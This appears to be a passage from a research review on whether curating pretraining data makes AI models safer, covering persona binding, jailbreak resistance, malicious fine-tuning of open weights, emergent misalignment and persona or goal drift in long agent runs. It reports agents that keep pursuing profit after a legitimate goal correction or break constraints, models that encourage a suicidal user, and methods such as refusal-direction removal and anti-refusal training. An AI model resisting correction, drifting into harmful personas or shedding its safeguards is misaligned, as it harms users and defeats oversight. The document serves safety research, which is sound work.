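At the smaller size, the five models chose the risky option at nearly the same rate, between 62.7% and 67.0%. The model with reflections throughout followed the constitution in 37% of situations, compared with 26% for the ordinary model and 25% for guessing. Minder and colleagues conclude that early reflections become more valuable as training grows. This could be right, but it rests on two sizes that differ in both parameters and tokens, with a single run for each corpus. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. Even without that variation, some intervals overlap at the smaller size,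 including those of the filtered model and the model with reflections in midtraining.

The models were also too small to take the tests in the usual way, because they chose the first option about 95% of the time when asked to answer with a letter. The researchers instead compared the probabilities of the letters while rotating the options. This cancels the bias toward the first option, but it measures which answer a model leans toward rather than what it would actually do.

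The results on timing conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, whose documents about well-behaved AI worked about as well at the very end of training as throughout. This may be because most of those documents described situations very similar to the test questions, so training on them briefly at the end was enough to teach the right answers. The reflections commented on ordinary web pages, so a model had to learn something more general from them to do well on dilemmas about AI, which may take longer. OpenAI's larger experiment fits this explanation, since its documents came after standard pretraining and changed the model's behavior little except on questions like those in the documents.

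### Persona binding

The advantage on both tests was small until post-training. At the end of pretraining, the larger model with reflections followed the constitution in 52.1% of situations and the ordinary model in 49.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the dilemmas, the gap was 2.8 points, and it grew to 18.2 after the same post-training. The tests before and after post-training used different prompts, so their absolute scores aren't comparable, but the change in the gap is large.

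Post-training mostly made different models more alike in the experiments by Tice and colleagues and by Baines and colleagues, but here it made them more different. Minder and colleagues explain this by persona binding, in which post-training links the assistant role to a persona that the model already has. In the mixture model, if the answers used for fine-tuning sound like the reflections, they are strong evidence for the persona that wrote the reflections. Fine-tuning can then select that persona, along with values that don't appear in the answers. An ordinary model has no such persona, so it has to learn the answers more or less one habit at a time.

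Two further experiments support this. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the original answers, which don't sound like the reflections, the advantage in the dilemmas did not appear. Reusing the marker from pretraining made little difference, so the persona seems to depend more on the answers themselves than on the marker in front of them.

In the other experiment, they removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The ordinary model then never cited that article, because nothing in its training data mentioned it. The model with reflections throughout pretraining still cited articles removed this way 21% as often as it did after the full fine-tuning, so part of its persona came from pretraining. But a model can cite an article without obeying it, and some of the shipping clerks trained by Baines and colleagues recited their charter and then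 ignored it.

Binding makes the benefit of curation depend on a later training stage, which another team may control. A developer could spend a lot on reflections and then lose much of the benefit by fine-tuning on ordinary answers.

### Good values without resistance

Changes that affected the models' values often had little effect on their resistance to jailbreaks, and the reverse was also true.

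| Change | Values | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Reflections throughout pretraining | Much better at the larger size | Better |
| Reflections only in midtraining | Hardly better | At least as good as with reflections throughout |
| More safety examples in post-training | Little change | Much better, with little further gain above 5% of examples |
| Removing the refusal direction | Worse, but models with early reflections keep their lead | Largely lost in every model |
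| Further training on chemistry | Worse, but models with early reflections keep their lead | Largely lost in every model |

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a model's refusals largely depend on a direction in its activations, called the refusal direction. Removing it requires access to the weights. The removal reduced resistance most in the models with reflections, perhaps because better alignment can make harmful behaviour easier to locate inside a network, an idea known as the alignment paradox. General ability changed by at most three percentage points, so the removal had not simply broken the models.

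The chemistry result is more worrying because nobody was trying to make the models unsafe. Minder and colleagues trained the finished assistants on 60,000 examples of educational chemistry text, then made harmful requests in plain words, without any attack. About 2% of the requests succeeded before this training, and between 20% and 60% succeeded afterwards, depending on the model. Early reflections gave no clear protection. For the requests that succeeded, a user only had to ask the question up to five times. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2%. A company that adapts an assistant to its own field can therefore remove its resistance to harmful requests by accident, but can avoid this by including a relatively small number of the original safety examples.

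The models with the best values were not the hardest to jailbreak, as they should have been if the prior probability of a malicious persona determined both a model's default behavior and its resistance to attack. This may be because a model can give a harmful answer without adopting a malicious persona. Someone who explains how to pick a lock may be malicious, but may also just like explaining things. A corpus contains huge numbers of obliging people who answer whatever they are asked, and reflections on dishonesty and cruelty do little to make them rarer. Safety examples in post-training do address this problem, because they show an otherwise helpful assistant declining a request.

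If this explanation is right, a jailbreak test and a dilemma test measure the prior probabilities of different personas. Curation against malice could therefore make an assistant much less likely to deceive its users but still leave it easy to talk into helping with a burglary.

### The cheapest route

The averages also combine attacks with very different success rates. Across the five larger models, two of the eight collections succeeded on fewer than 1% of requests, while PAIR, an automated attack, had the highest rate at 45%. PAIR was allowed up to twelve attempts per request and most others had five, which explains some of the difference. Reflections generally helped most against the stronger attacks, but the curated models were not much harder to break with PAIR.

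An attacker can choose the easiest method, so curation makes a jailbreak harder only by as much as it raises the minimum effort required. Suppose three methods would take an attacker 1, 10 and 40 hours, an average of 17. A defence that doubles the time for the two slower methods raises the average to about 34 hours, but the attacker still needs only one hour. A defence that raises the fastest method from one hour to five increases the average only to about 18 hours, but the attacker now needs five times as long, so comparing averages would favour the less effective defence.

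Average success rates have the same problem. If eight attacks on the same set of requests succeed 12% of the time on average, an attacker who tries all eight might succeed on as few as 12% of the requests, if the attacks all work on the same ones, or as many as 96%, if no two work on the same request. A team can find the actual figure by counting the requests on which at least one attack worked.

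Repeated sampling further widens the gap between what a test finds and what a user can get. If a harmful answer appears in 1% of samples, a test that draws five answers has about a 5% chance of including one, while a user who draws 100 has about a 63% chance.

The average is somewhat useful for predicting how often casual misuse succeeds, because many people who want a harmful answer will try one or two familiar prompts and give up. For this purpose, it should be weighted by how often people actually try each prompt. But once one skilled person has found a jailbreak and published it, everyone else only has to copy it, so a longer prompt is hardly an obstacle. The developer's best hope may then be that curation delayed the first discovery.

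Neither study measured that delay. Bigelow and colleagues counted the examples needed to reach a persona but did not vary the corpus, while Minder and colleagues varied the corpus but reported success rates for fixed attacks. Researchers could combine the two approaches fairly simply by fitting the log-odds equation to each of the five models, whose weights are public. If curation only makes a persona rarer, b should differ between the models while γ and α stay the same. If γ rises as b falls, the curated model may be safer in ordinary use but no harder to jailbreak.

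## What does curation cost someone who fine-tunes open weights?

A company that runs an assistant on its own computers can screen requests, block answers and ban users. It loses these controls when it publishes the model's weights, and it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune the model on text they choose. This can add to what the model has learned, whereas a prompt can only reweight it.

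*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two aims of malicious fine-tuning. Anti-refusal training makes a model answer requests it used to decline. Capability training makes it better at something dangerous, such as biology. In the mixture model, anti-refusal training selects behaviour the model can already produce, while capability training may have to teach it something its corpus left out.

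Selecting a persona and teaching the model what that persona knows take separate effort. Making a persona a hundred times rarer adds only 4.6 nats to the information an ideal learner needs to select it. The effort of teaching depends instead on how much knowledge the model lacks. In the toy model by Donoway and colleagues, a learner that lacks 1,000 concepts instead of 100 needs about 7,500 random examples instead of 520. Someone who wants a model to act as a competent poisoner may therefore need only a few examples to make it willing and spend nearly all the effort on teaching it the knowledge.

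### A filter for dangerous biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) measured how hard it is to teach a model knowledge that a filter kept out of its pretraining data. The paper used knowledge of subjects such as virology and genetic engineering as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice benchmark, tests this stand-in knowledge.

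The researchers used a language model to extract a list of 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 papers on these subjects. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which amounted to 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. On a varied test set, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of those it flagged were harmless. A weaker filter rechecked the flagged midtraining documents with a small classifier and removed only 5.0% of all midtraining documents. Even the most thorough filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

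The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, without any assistant training. WMDP-Bio scores can overstate a model's knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question. They also used a completion test, which compares the probabilities the model gives to each answer without showing it the options. General ability in the table is the average score on four standard tests.

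| Corpus | Multiple choice | Completion | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the completion test, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. Their higher multiple-choice scores may come from shortcuts that the researchers failed to remove. The unfiltered model did little better on the completion test, beating random guessing by only 11 points, so these results may not carry over to models that would score much higher without filtering.

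### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 papers about the filtered subjects, in two passes totaling 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. This was a demanding test of the filter because the papers included some that the benchmark's creators had used to write the questions. The researchers report that the filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, though they may still have learned some of the material.

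For comparison, the researchers protected the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which trains small added matrices to scramble the model's activations when it processes text on a forbidden subject. They also tried a version with adversarial training, which trains the model to withstand disturbances to its activations. Before any fine-tuning, these safeguards worked about as well as filtering. The researchers estimate that filtering withstood fine-tuning for more than ten times as long. Other methods for making models resist tampering have usually failed within several hundred steps.

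In the most informative comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the filtered subjects. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores did not change. The articles can hardly have taught a model virology, so the knowledge that came back must already have been in the weights. Circuit breaking had only made it harder to reach, whereas filtering seems to have kept the model from learning it. The same test could help with personas. If an unwanted persona returns after training on unrelated text, the safeguard had only suppressed it.

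Filtering did worse against one attack that adds tuned disturbances to the model's activations. The attack raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount but did not work on the completion test, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it made the models better at guessing. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave more protection against it.

The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by adding synthetic documents full of false biology to midtraining, since a model that has learned wrong answers might be harder to teach the right ones. They found no convincing benefit, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. Perhaps the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

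### What the attack costs

Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which comes to about $60 at $1.75 per processor-hour, the rate Tice and colleagues assumed when pricing their own models. A few thousand more training steps would add very little, so O'Brien and colleagues don't think computing costs will stop anyone who can run the attack.

They expect the data to be the bigger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and test questions, which cover biology and other subjects, cost more than $200,000 to make, so they suggest that good fine-tuning data might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. An attacker who needs only the training data for one subject may pay much less than $200,000, but data on dangerous methods may be harder to find than papers about a harmless stand-in. Nobody has measured how much less effective the attack is with cheaper data.

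An attacker can avoid much of this effort by putting the missing knowledge in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the abstract.

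The researchers point out that someone who can find the right passage can also read it, so the model may not add much. This is convincing when one abstract answers the question, but less so when a project draws on hundreds of papers, since the attacker may not be able to combine them alone.

### Filtering a disposition

Willingness to help with harmful requests doesn't depend on rare facts, so filtering should do less to stop fine-tuning from producing it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on two 1.7-billion-parameter assistants from earlier work by Maini and colleagues. One had trained on an ordinary corpus and the other on a corpus filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They attacked both by fine-tuning them for about 1,200 steps on 3,900 harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

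The filtered assistant and its variants were only slightly more resistant to this fine-tuning than the unfiltered ones, and much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering can build lasting safeguards against precise knowledge from a small share of documents, but probably not against dispositions such as toxicity or a readiness to comply.

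The comparison is imperfect because the assistants were much smaller than the biology models, and the biology tests measured correct answers while this one measured compliance. Something other than the difference between knowledge and disposition may therefore explain the difference in results. Still, the results fit the expectation that selecting a disposition takes less fine-tuning effort than teaching missing knowledge, since even a filtered corpus contains many examples of obliging people.

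### Emergent misalignment after curation

Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code, one narrow kind of harmful answer, misbehaved broadly, and they called this effect emergent misalignment. It provides a fairly direct test of curation. If documents about well-behaved AI make a malicious persona much harder to select, a model pretrained on them should be less likely to become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on bad advice.

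Tice and colleagues ran this test on the four main models in *Alignment Pretraining*. They fine-tuned each model on ordinary questions with subtly harmful answers. One set gave bad medical advice, another encouraged risky investments, and a third recommended dangerous sports. Another language model then judged the fine-tuned models' replies to unrelated questions, counting a reply as misaligned only if it was also coherent.

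All four models became misaligned after training on each of the three sets, and no corpus consistently gave better results than the others. After training on the financial advice, the model that had been given text about aligned AI throughout its earlier training recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Every model also made substantially more misaligned choices on the team's own questions about AI dilemmas.

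The head start may have mattered so little because it was small. After the original post-training, the unfiltered model's odds of a misaligned choice were only about 5 times those of the model with alignment text, a difference of 1.6 nats. If each piece of bad advice gave 0.1 nats of evidence for a malicious persona, roughly 17 extra examples would make up the difference. The shipping clerk result, in which 164 conflicting samples nearly erased the charter, is also consistent with this explanation.

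The calculation assumes that the dilemmas and the bad advice involve the same persona, which may be wrong. The added documents described AIs that refuse to deceive their developers, and the filter removed text about AI, so the corpus still described many reckless doctors and dishonest financial advisers. Documents aimed at that kind of character might have worked better. Tice and colleagues also compared the models after the harmful training had finished, so curation may have delayed the change without preventing it.

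### Do models return to what they learned first?

Most people who fine-tune an open model want it to do something useful, such as write better code, and would prefer to keep its good behaviour. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. If so, fine-tuning may remove the good behaviour even when nobody wants it to. The paper also reports that this effect is stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining data.

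Their theory treats a model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in few bits. It considers three datasets: a very large one for pretraining, a smaller one for alignment, and a still smaller one for later fine-tuning. As the last one grows, the model compresses the other two less well. The theorem relates the speeds at which this happens:

loss of compression on alignment data ≈ k × loss of compression on pretraining data

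Here k is the size of the pretraining dataset divided by the size of the alignment dataset, and the relation holds up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

Tice and colleagues used about 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion in supervised fine-tuning, so k would be about 140. If later training raised a model's loss on its pretraining text by 0.001 bits per token, it would raise the loss on its alignment data by roughly 0.14 bits per token, ignoring the constant.

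With an ordinary corpus, elasticity helps the attacker, because a small amount of training undoes the developer's work. Curation could help the defender by giving the model better behaviour to return to, but this depends on how much curated data there is. The theorem assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together, so larger datasets are more durable regardless of the order of training. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of documents about aligned AI, not much more than the 4 billion in supervised fine-tuning. On this theory, the effect of those documents should be only slightly more durable than the post-training that developers worry about losing. Curation would benefit more from elasticity if it changed a large part of the corpus.

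Tice and colleagues also tested directly for elasticity, the tendency of a model to return to its pretraining behaviour when it is trained further. They trained their finished assistants on another 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions, in about 1.9 million conversations. Whichever corpus they had started from, the models generally kept their rates of misaligned choices from the end of post-training. The most informative case is the model trained on text about misaligned AI throughout pretraining, because post-training had more than halved its rate on the article questions and a return to the earlier rate would have been easy to see.

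This helps anyone who adapts a curated model to harmless work, though it depends on what is in the new data. Python exercises contain little about whether an AI should deceive its developers. But Minder and colleagues found that further training on chemistry largely removed their models' resistance to harmful requests, regardless of the pretraining corpus.

An attacker who wants a malicious assistant will train on malicious answers and doesn't have to rely on elasticity. The tests of emergent misalignment suggest that a curated corpus offers little protection against such training. Elasticity matters more for predicting accidental changes to safety training.

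### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. They assumed the attacker was a skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

Removing the refusals took only an extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. This brought the refusal rate close to zero, and the model kept its general ability. On one set of long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the approximate expert score of 20%.

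Teaching the model new skills was harder. Wallace and colleagues trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist biology data. Some of that data targeted its weakness at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, but it still did worse than human experts at that task. They attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the loss of refusals. In cybersecurity, where the original model never refused on their tests, training on 264 practice challenges produced no clear improvement.

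The fine-tuned model scored below o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached the company's "High" level of capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The group's conclusion applies only to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the "High" level if progress continued.

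The study offers only limited evidence about curation. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the model's pretraining data and roughly halved the text from several other biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The two models did about equally well on biology. Halving the text on a subject may leave more than enough to learn from, whereas *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly all of it.

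Wallace and colleagues did not try putting the filtered documents back, and they acknowledge that this might have improved the model further. Their worst case therefore leaves out the attack that most directly tests a knowledge filter, so the gpt-oss result cannot show whether its filter would have made that attack difficult.

The cost of attacking one model also matters less when the attacker can choose another. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. A filter therefore can't raise an attacker's costs above the cost of starting from an unfiltered model, which may be free to download. If no unfiltered model were available, the attacker could train one. Tice and colleagues estimate that training one of their 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch costs about $35,000, which may be less than the cost of good data for teaching a filtered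 model. Training a larger model from scratch costs far more, so a filter could be a serious obstacle if every developer of comparable open models used one.

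## Does curation prevent drift during long autonomous runs?

We don't yet know whether curation prevents drift, which is a change in the persona an assistant writes from during a long autonomous run. An assistant that spends a day repairing a codebase, for example, may take thousands of steps, reading its own notes and the output of programs, with nobody attacking it or watching it closely. Tice and colleagues, Minder and colleagues and OpenAI varied the corpus but didn't follow their models through long runs, while the main studies of drift tested models as released. Any answer therefore has to start from what causes drift.

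### A model that reads only its own text

It is tempting to think that small lapses add up, with one sarcastic remark making the next more likely until the villain takes over. In the ideal mixture this doesn't happen on average. If the villain's current weight is w, the model writes token x with probability w × V(x) + (1 − w) × R(x), and the villain's weight then becomes

w × V(x) / (w × V(x) + (1 − w) × R(x)).

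The expected new weight is the sum, over all tokens, of each token's probability times the new weight that token would produce. The probability cancels the new weight's denominator, which leaves the sum of w × V(x). That sum is w, because the villain's probabilities add up to 1.

For example, suppose the villain has a weight of 10% and makes a sarcastic remark in 30% of messages, while the other personas do so in 10%. The model's next message then has a 12% chance of being sarcastic, which would raise the villain's weight to 25%, and an 88% chance of not being sarcastic, which would lower it to about 8%. The average is still 10%, because the small drop is much more likely than the large rise.

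As a run's text grows, it reveals its author, so a villain that starts with a weight of 10% approaches 100% in about a tenth of runs and zero in the rest. A bad run would look like an assistant slowly turning into a villain, although in the mixture model the persona was drawn before the first word. If the villain's starting weight is p, the chance that its weight *ever* reaches some level c is at most p/c. With a starting weight of 0.01%, at most one run in 5,000 ever reaches even odds. Curation that makes the villain a hundred times rarer would therefore make bad runs a hundred times rarer too, regardless of their length.

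This result requires a model that infers perfectly and picks tokens with exactly the probabilities it computed. Many products pick likely tokens more often than those probabilities imply, which tends to favour the most common persona. In the example, a model that always chose the likelier option would never be sarcastic, so the villain's weight would keep falling. The result also doesn't cover text from outside the model, such as a user's messages.

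### Models as imperfect readers

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested a closely related prediction. If a model reads the results for half the patients in a drug trial and then invents the other half, the invented patients add no new information, so on average they shouldn't change what the model predicts for the next real patient. In tests of this kind on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using simple synthetic data, the predictions were stable over short stretches of invented data but drifted over longer ones in some settings.

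The experiments used old models and sequences whose order doesn't matter, whereas order usually matters in prose. They also give no reason to think that the errors favour bad personas. They do show that a language model's predictions can shift on average as it conditions on its own output, which wouldn't happen with an ideal mixture.

Models can drift during long runs by forgetting their opening instructions, even though age alone is no reason to discount them. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several experiments in which models followed these instructions less and less as a conversation grew, in one case noticeably within eight rounds. A proposed cause is attention decay, in which the instructions get a smaller share of the model's attention as other text accumulates. In one of these experiments, the models eventually went back to their default way of responding. If that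 is common, the default persona matters more in a long run than in a short one, because the model returns to it as the instructions lose influence. Curation could then help, to the extent that it still affects the default persona after post-training.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of the same model debate controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a vector that represents its meaning and subtracted the average for its topic. Different models' debates began in much the same region, then each model's debates moved towards a region typical of that model. This also happened when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing ones.

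The score for how well these regions are separated is less convincing than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's replies. Two models with identical distributions of final replies would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The plotted paths are better evidence, as are the repeated runs, which ended in similar places. But the end of a debate always reads differently from its beginning, so a change in the text may not be a change of persona.

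Ko and Geiping also describe a case that Anthropic reported in 2025. When copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. If the model were an ideal mixture of personas, a mystic persona could write 90% of the conversations only if it had a weight of 90% from the start. So either the ordinary Assistant talks like this when talking to a copy of itself, or the model amplified small tendencies in its own text.

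### Characters who change partway

A corpus also contains people who change, such as a loyal servant who poisons his master late in a novel. He can be represented in the mixture as one character whose writing includes the betrayal. The characters' weights then don't drift on average, but the behaviour still gets worse as the story goes on.

The simplest way to describe drift is as a constant hazard, a fixed chance h that the model switches to the bad persona at each step. The chance of at least one switch within n steps is then 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. The hazards in this table are invented.

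| Chance of a switch per step | Within 1,000 steps | Within 10,000 steps | Within 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

If the chance of a persona switch at each step falls tenfold but developers make runs ten times as long, the risk per run stays the same. A 100-step test would also be a poor guide to that risk, because even at the original, higher rate it would catch a switch only 1% of the time.

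How much of a long run a model spends in a bad persona depends heavily on whether it can switch back. If it enters the persona with probability h at each step and leaves with probability g, it spends a fraction h/(h + g) of a long run there. With h at 1 in 10,000 and g at 1 in 100, that is about 1%. If g is zero, the model enters the bad persona and stays there in every run that goes on long enough.

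Curation might lower the hazard h by removing stories of betrayal, or by adding long stories in which an AI has opportunities to betray people for years and never takes them. Short stories about well-behaved AIs would be weaker evidence, since a traitor also behaves well at first. None of this would do much about a schemer who is waiting for one particular opportunity, because its hazard is close to zero until the opportunity arrives and then very high.

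### The Waluigi effect

In 2023 the writer Cleo Nardo argued that a model that has switched to a bad persona will tend to stay in it. This was part of what Nardo called the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. Nardo's main claim was that training a model to have a good trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out, because a detailed description of a hero contains most of what a model needs to write his enemy, who has the same traits with some of them reversed.

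The Waluigi effect is the proposed tendency for training a model towards a trait to make the opposite trait easier to elicit. The LessWrong page *Waluigi effect* lists stories about characters who turn out to have been evil all along as one cause, and a developer could make such stories rarer in the corpus. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* argues that the effect shouldn't occur when the trait is simple and the data already contain both it and its opposite.

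Nardo argued that in a long enough conversation, a chatbot would turn hostile and stay that way. Polite people are polite nearly all the time, but a hostile person may also be polite for hours before showing any hostility. Polite messages are therefore consistent with either character, but a single hostile message rules out the polite one. As evidence, Nardo pointed to conversations from early 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot became hostile and didn't become friendly again.

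Readers soon noticed a mistake in this. Polite messages never rule out the bad character, but they are cumulative evidence against it. Suppose the good character is always polite, the bad one is polite half the time, and they start with equal weights. Each polite message then doubles the odds in favour of the good character, so after ten in a row the bad character's weight is down to 1 in 1,025. The chance of ever seeing a hostile message approaches 50%, the bad character's starting weight, rather than 100%.

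The argument is stronger if the model has a limited memory. If a model can see only the last ten messages, the bad character's weight can never fall below 1 in 1,025, so every new message has at least a 1 in 2,050 chance of being hostile. Over 1,000 messages, the chance of at least one hostile message is at least about 39%. If the bad character then stays openly hostile, the model never recovers. Nardo accepted that collapse isn't inevitable and that a limited memory makes it more likely. Autonomous agents have a similar problem, because the software that runs them periodically replaces old text with a summary (compaction).

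The asymmetry also holds more for stories than for assistants. Post-training can include conversations in which an assistant slips, corrects itself and carries on, and a model trained on them should be quite likely to recover from a slip.

### What moves a model away from the Assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured drift using models' internal activations. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 275 roles ranging from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role to the default Assistant. Steering two base models along this direction produced more self-descriptions as therapists or consultants and fewer that mentioned a religious purpose. The Assistant thus seems to be built partly from helpful human characters learned in pretraining, which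 is some reason to think that a different pretraining corpus could change it.

Lu and colleagues measured drift by having other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four kinds of subject. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing. They moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about whether AI is conscious.

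The text of the latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in how close the next reply was to the Assistant, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model's position therefore seems to depend mainly on what the user has just written, and much less on where the model was before. But the users' messages became more intense as the conversations went on, so some of the buildup may have been in those messages.

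One conversation suggests that a model doesn't always get stuck in a bad persona. The user told a Qwen model to play a broker of illegal financial information, and it complied. After the user asked a series of practical questions, the model's activations returned to the Assistant's normal range. It then refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the repeated samples.

A model can move away from the Assistant without becoming dangerous. An angel and a demon are about equally far from it, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Overall, the distance after one reply correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers to the next question. In some of the longer conversations, the Qwen model assured a user with growing delusions that they were not losing touch with reality, and a Llama model encouraged a simulated user who was expressing suicidal thoughts.

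Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum for how Assistant-like the activations can be. If a stands for a layer's activations, v for the axis (scaled to length 1) and c for the minimum, the new activations are

a + max(0, c − a·v) × v

The term a·v measures how far the activations lie along the axis. If it is 3 and the minimum is 5, the method adds 2 units of v. If it is 7, nothing changes. The method reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% when applied to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80, without lowering performance on four standard tests. The evidence that it prevents drift is more limited and consists of a few conversations replayed with the same user messages.

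Capping is applied while the model is running, whatever corpus it was trained on. It keeps the model near the Assistant, which is only useful if the Assistant has good values. Curation and capping could therefore complement each other, with the corpus helping to shape the character and capping keeping the model close to it. None of the three models had been through reasoning training, and 15 turns is much shorter than a day of autonomous work.

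### Thousands of steps of real coding

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied much longer runs. They collected 57 real sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, including one with 9,643 agent steps. At various points they copied the session, asked an unrelated question in the copy, such as what the model's favourite programming language was, and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't influence the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like a typical assistant, for instance by saying that it has no preferences.

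The researchers treated the session with 9,643 steps as representative. When given text from it, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than when given filler. The session came from Claude Code, so for most of these models the text was another model's work.

Across all the sessions, the shift was already there at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. If the models had a constant chance of drifting at each step, it would have grown. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions had about the same effect, so the models seem to have been adapting to the kind of text in their context. Compaction changed the score by only 0.03 points on average over 169 occasions, which doesn't support the worry about limited memory, at least for an assistant's manner. A short reminder that the model was an AI without preferences brought nearly all the tested models back to almost the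 maximum score.

The size of the shift is uncertain. One judge model estimated it at 0.165 points on average over the 57 sessions, but the combined estimate from five judges was only about 1% of the scale, and the judges didn't all agree on its direction. Admitting to liking Python is also harmless, so these scores provide little evidence about the assistant's values.

Models differed in how much they drifted. In the main comparison, Anthropic's models alone ranged from −0.05 to 0.83 points, and in a later extension Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points while GPT-6 hardly drifted. All these models presumably learned from much of the same web text, so later training may matter more than the corpus for this kind of drift, but developers don't publish enough about their corpora to check.

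### Agents that lose their goal

Goal drift, in which an agent abandons its assigned goal, can also occur without any change in the agent's manner. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models from 2024 manage a fund in a simulated stock market. They instructed the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, then showed it news articles and stakeholder emails that favoured the opposite goal but never ordered it to change. All four agents drifted to some extent. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue whatever pattern the context contained.

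*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with models from 2025, which kept to their goal for all 30 steps under the same pressure. The older GPT-4o-mini still drifted. The researchers then had the newer models continue for ten more steps from a transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted for 30. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had difficulty returning to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

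We would expect this from outside text under the mixture model. The transcript shows an agent that says it wants profit but buys something else, which is evidence about who is writing. If each of the 30 steps provided half a nat of evidence for such an agent, the transcript would add 15 nats, while curation that makes one a hundred times rarer subtracts only 4.6. This matters because agents increasingly take over work from other agents.

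An agent's tendency to continue its own pattern makes it resist pressure from emails, but may also make it resist a legitimate correction. In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, and the researchers then rewrote its instructions to make reducing emissions its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit.

Values from training may affect which way an agent drifts. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents a constraint to follow through multi-step tasks, and found that they broke some constraints much more readily than others. It identifies three likely factors, which are how well the constraint fits the model's own values, pressure from the environment, and accumulated context. Curation could plausibly change the first. An agent with better values might then be more likely to depart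 from a bad instruction, which is an improvement only if its judgement is better than the instruction writer's.

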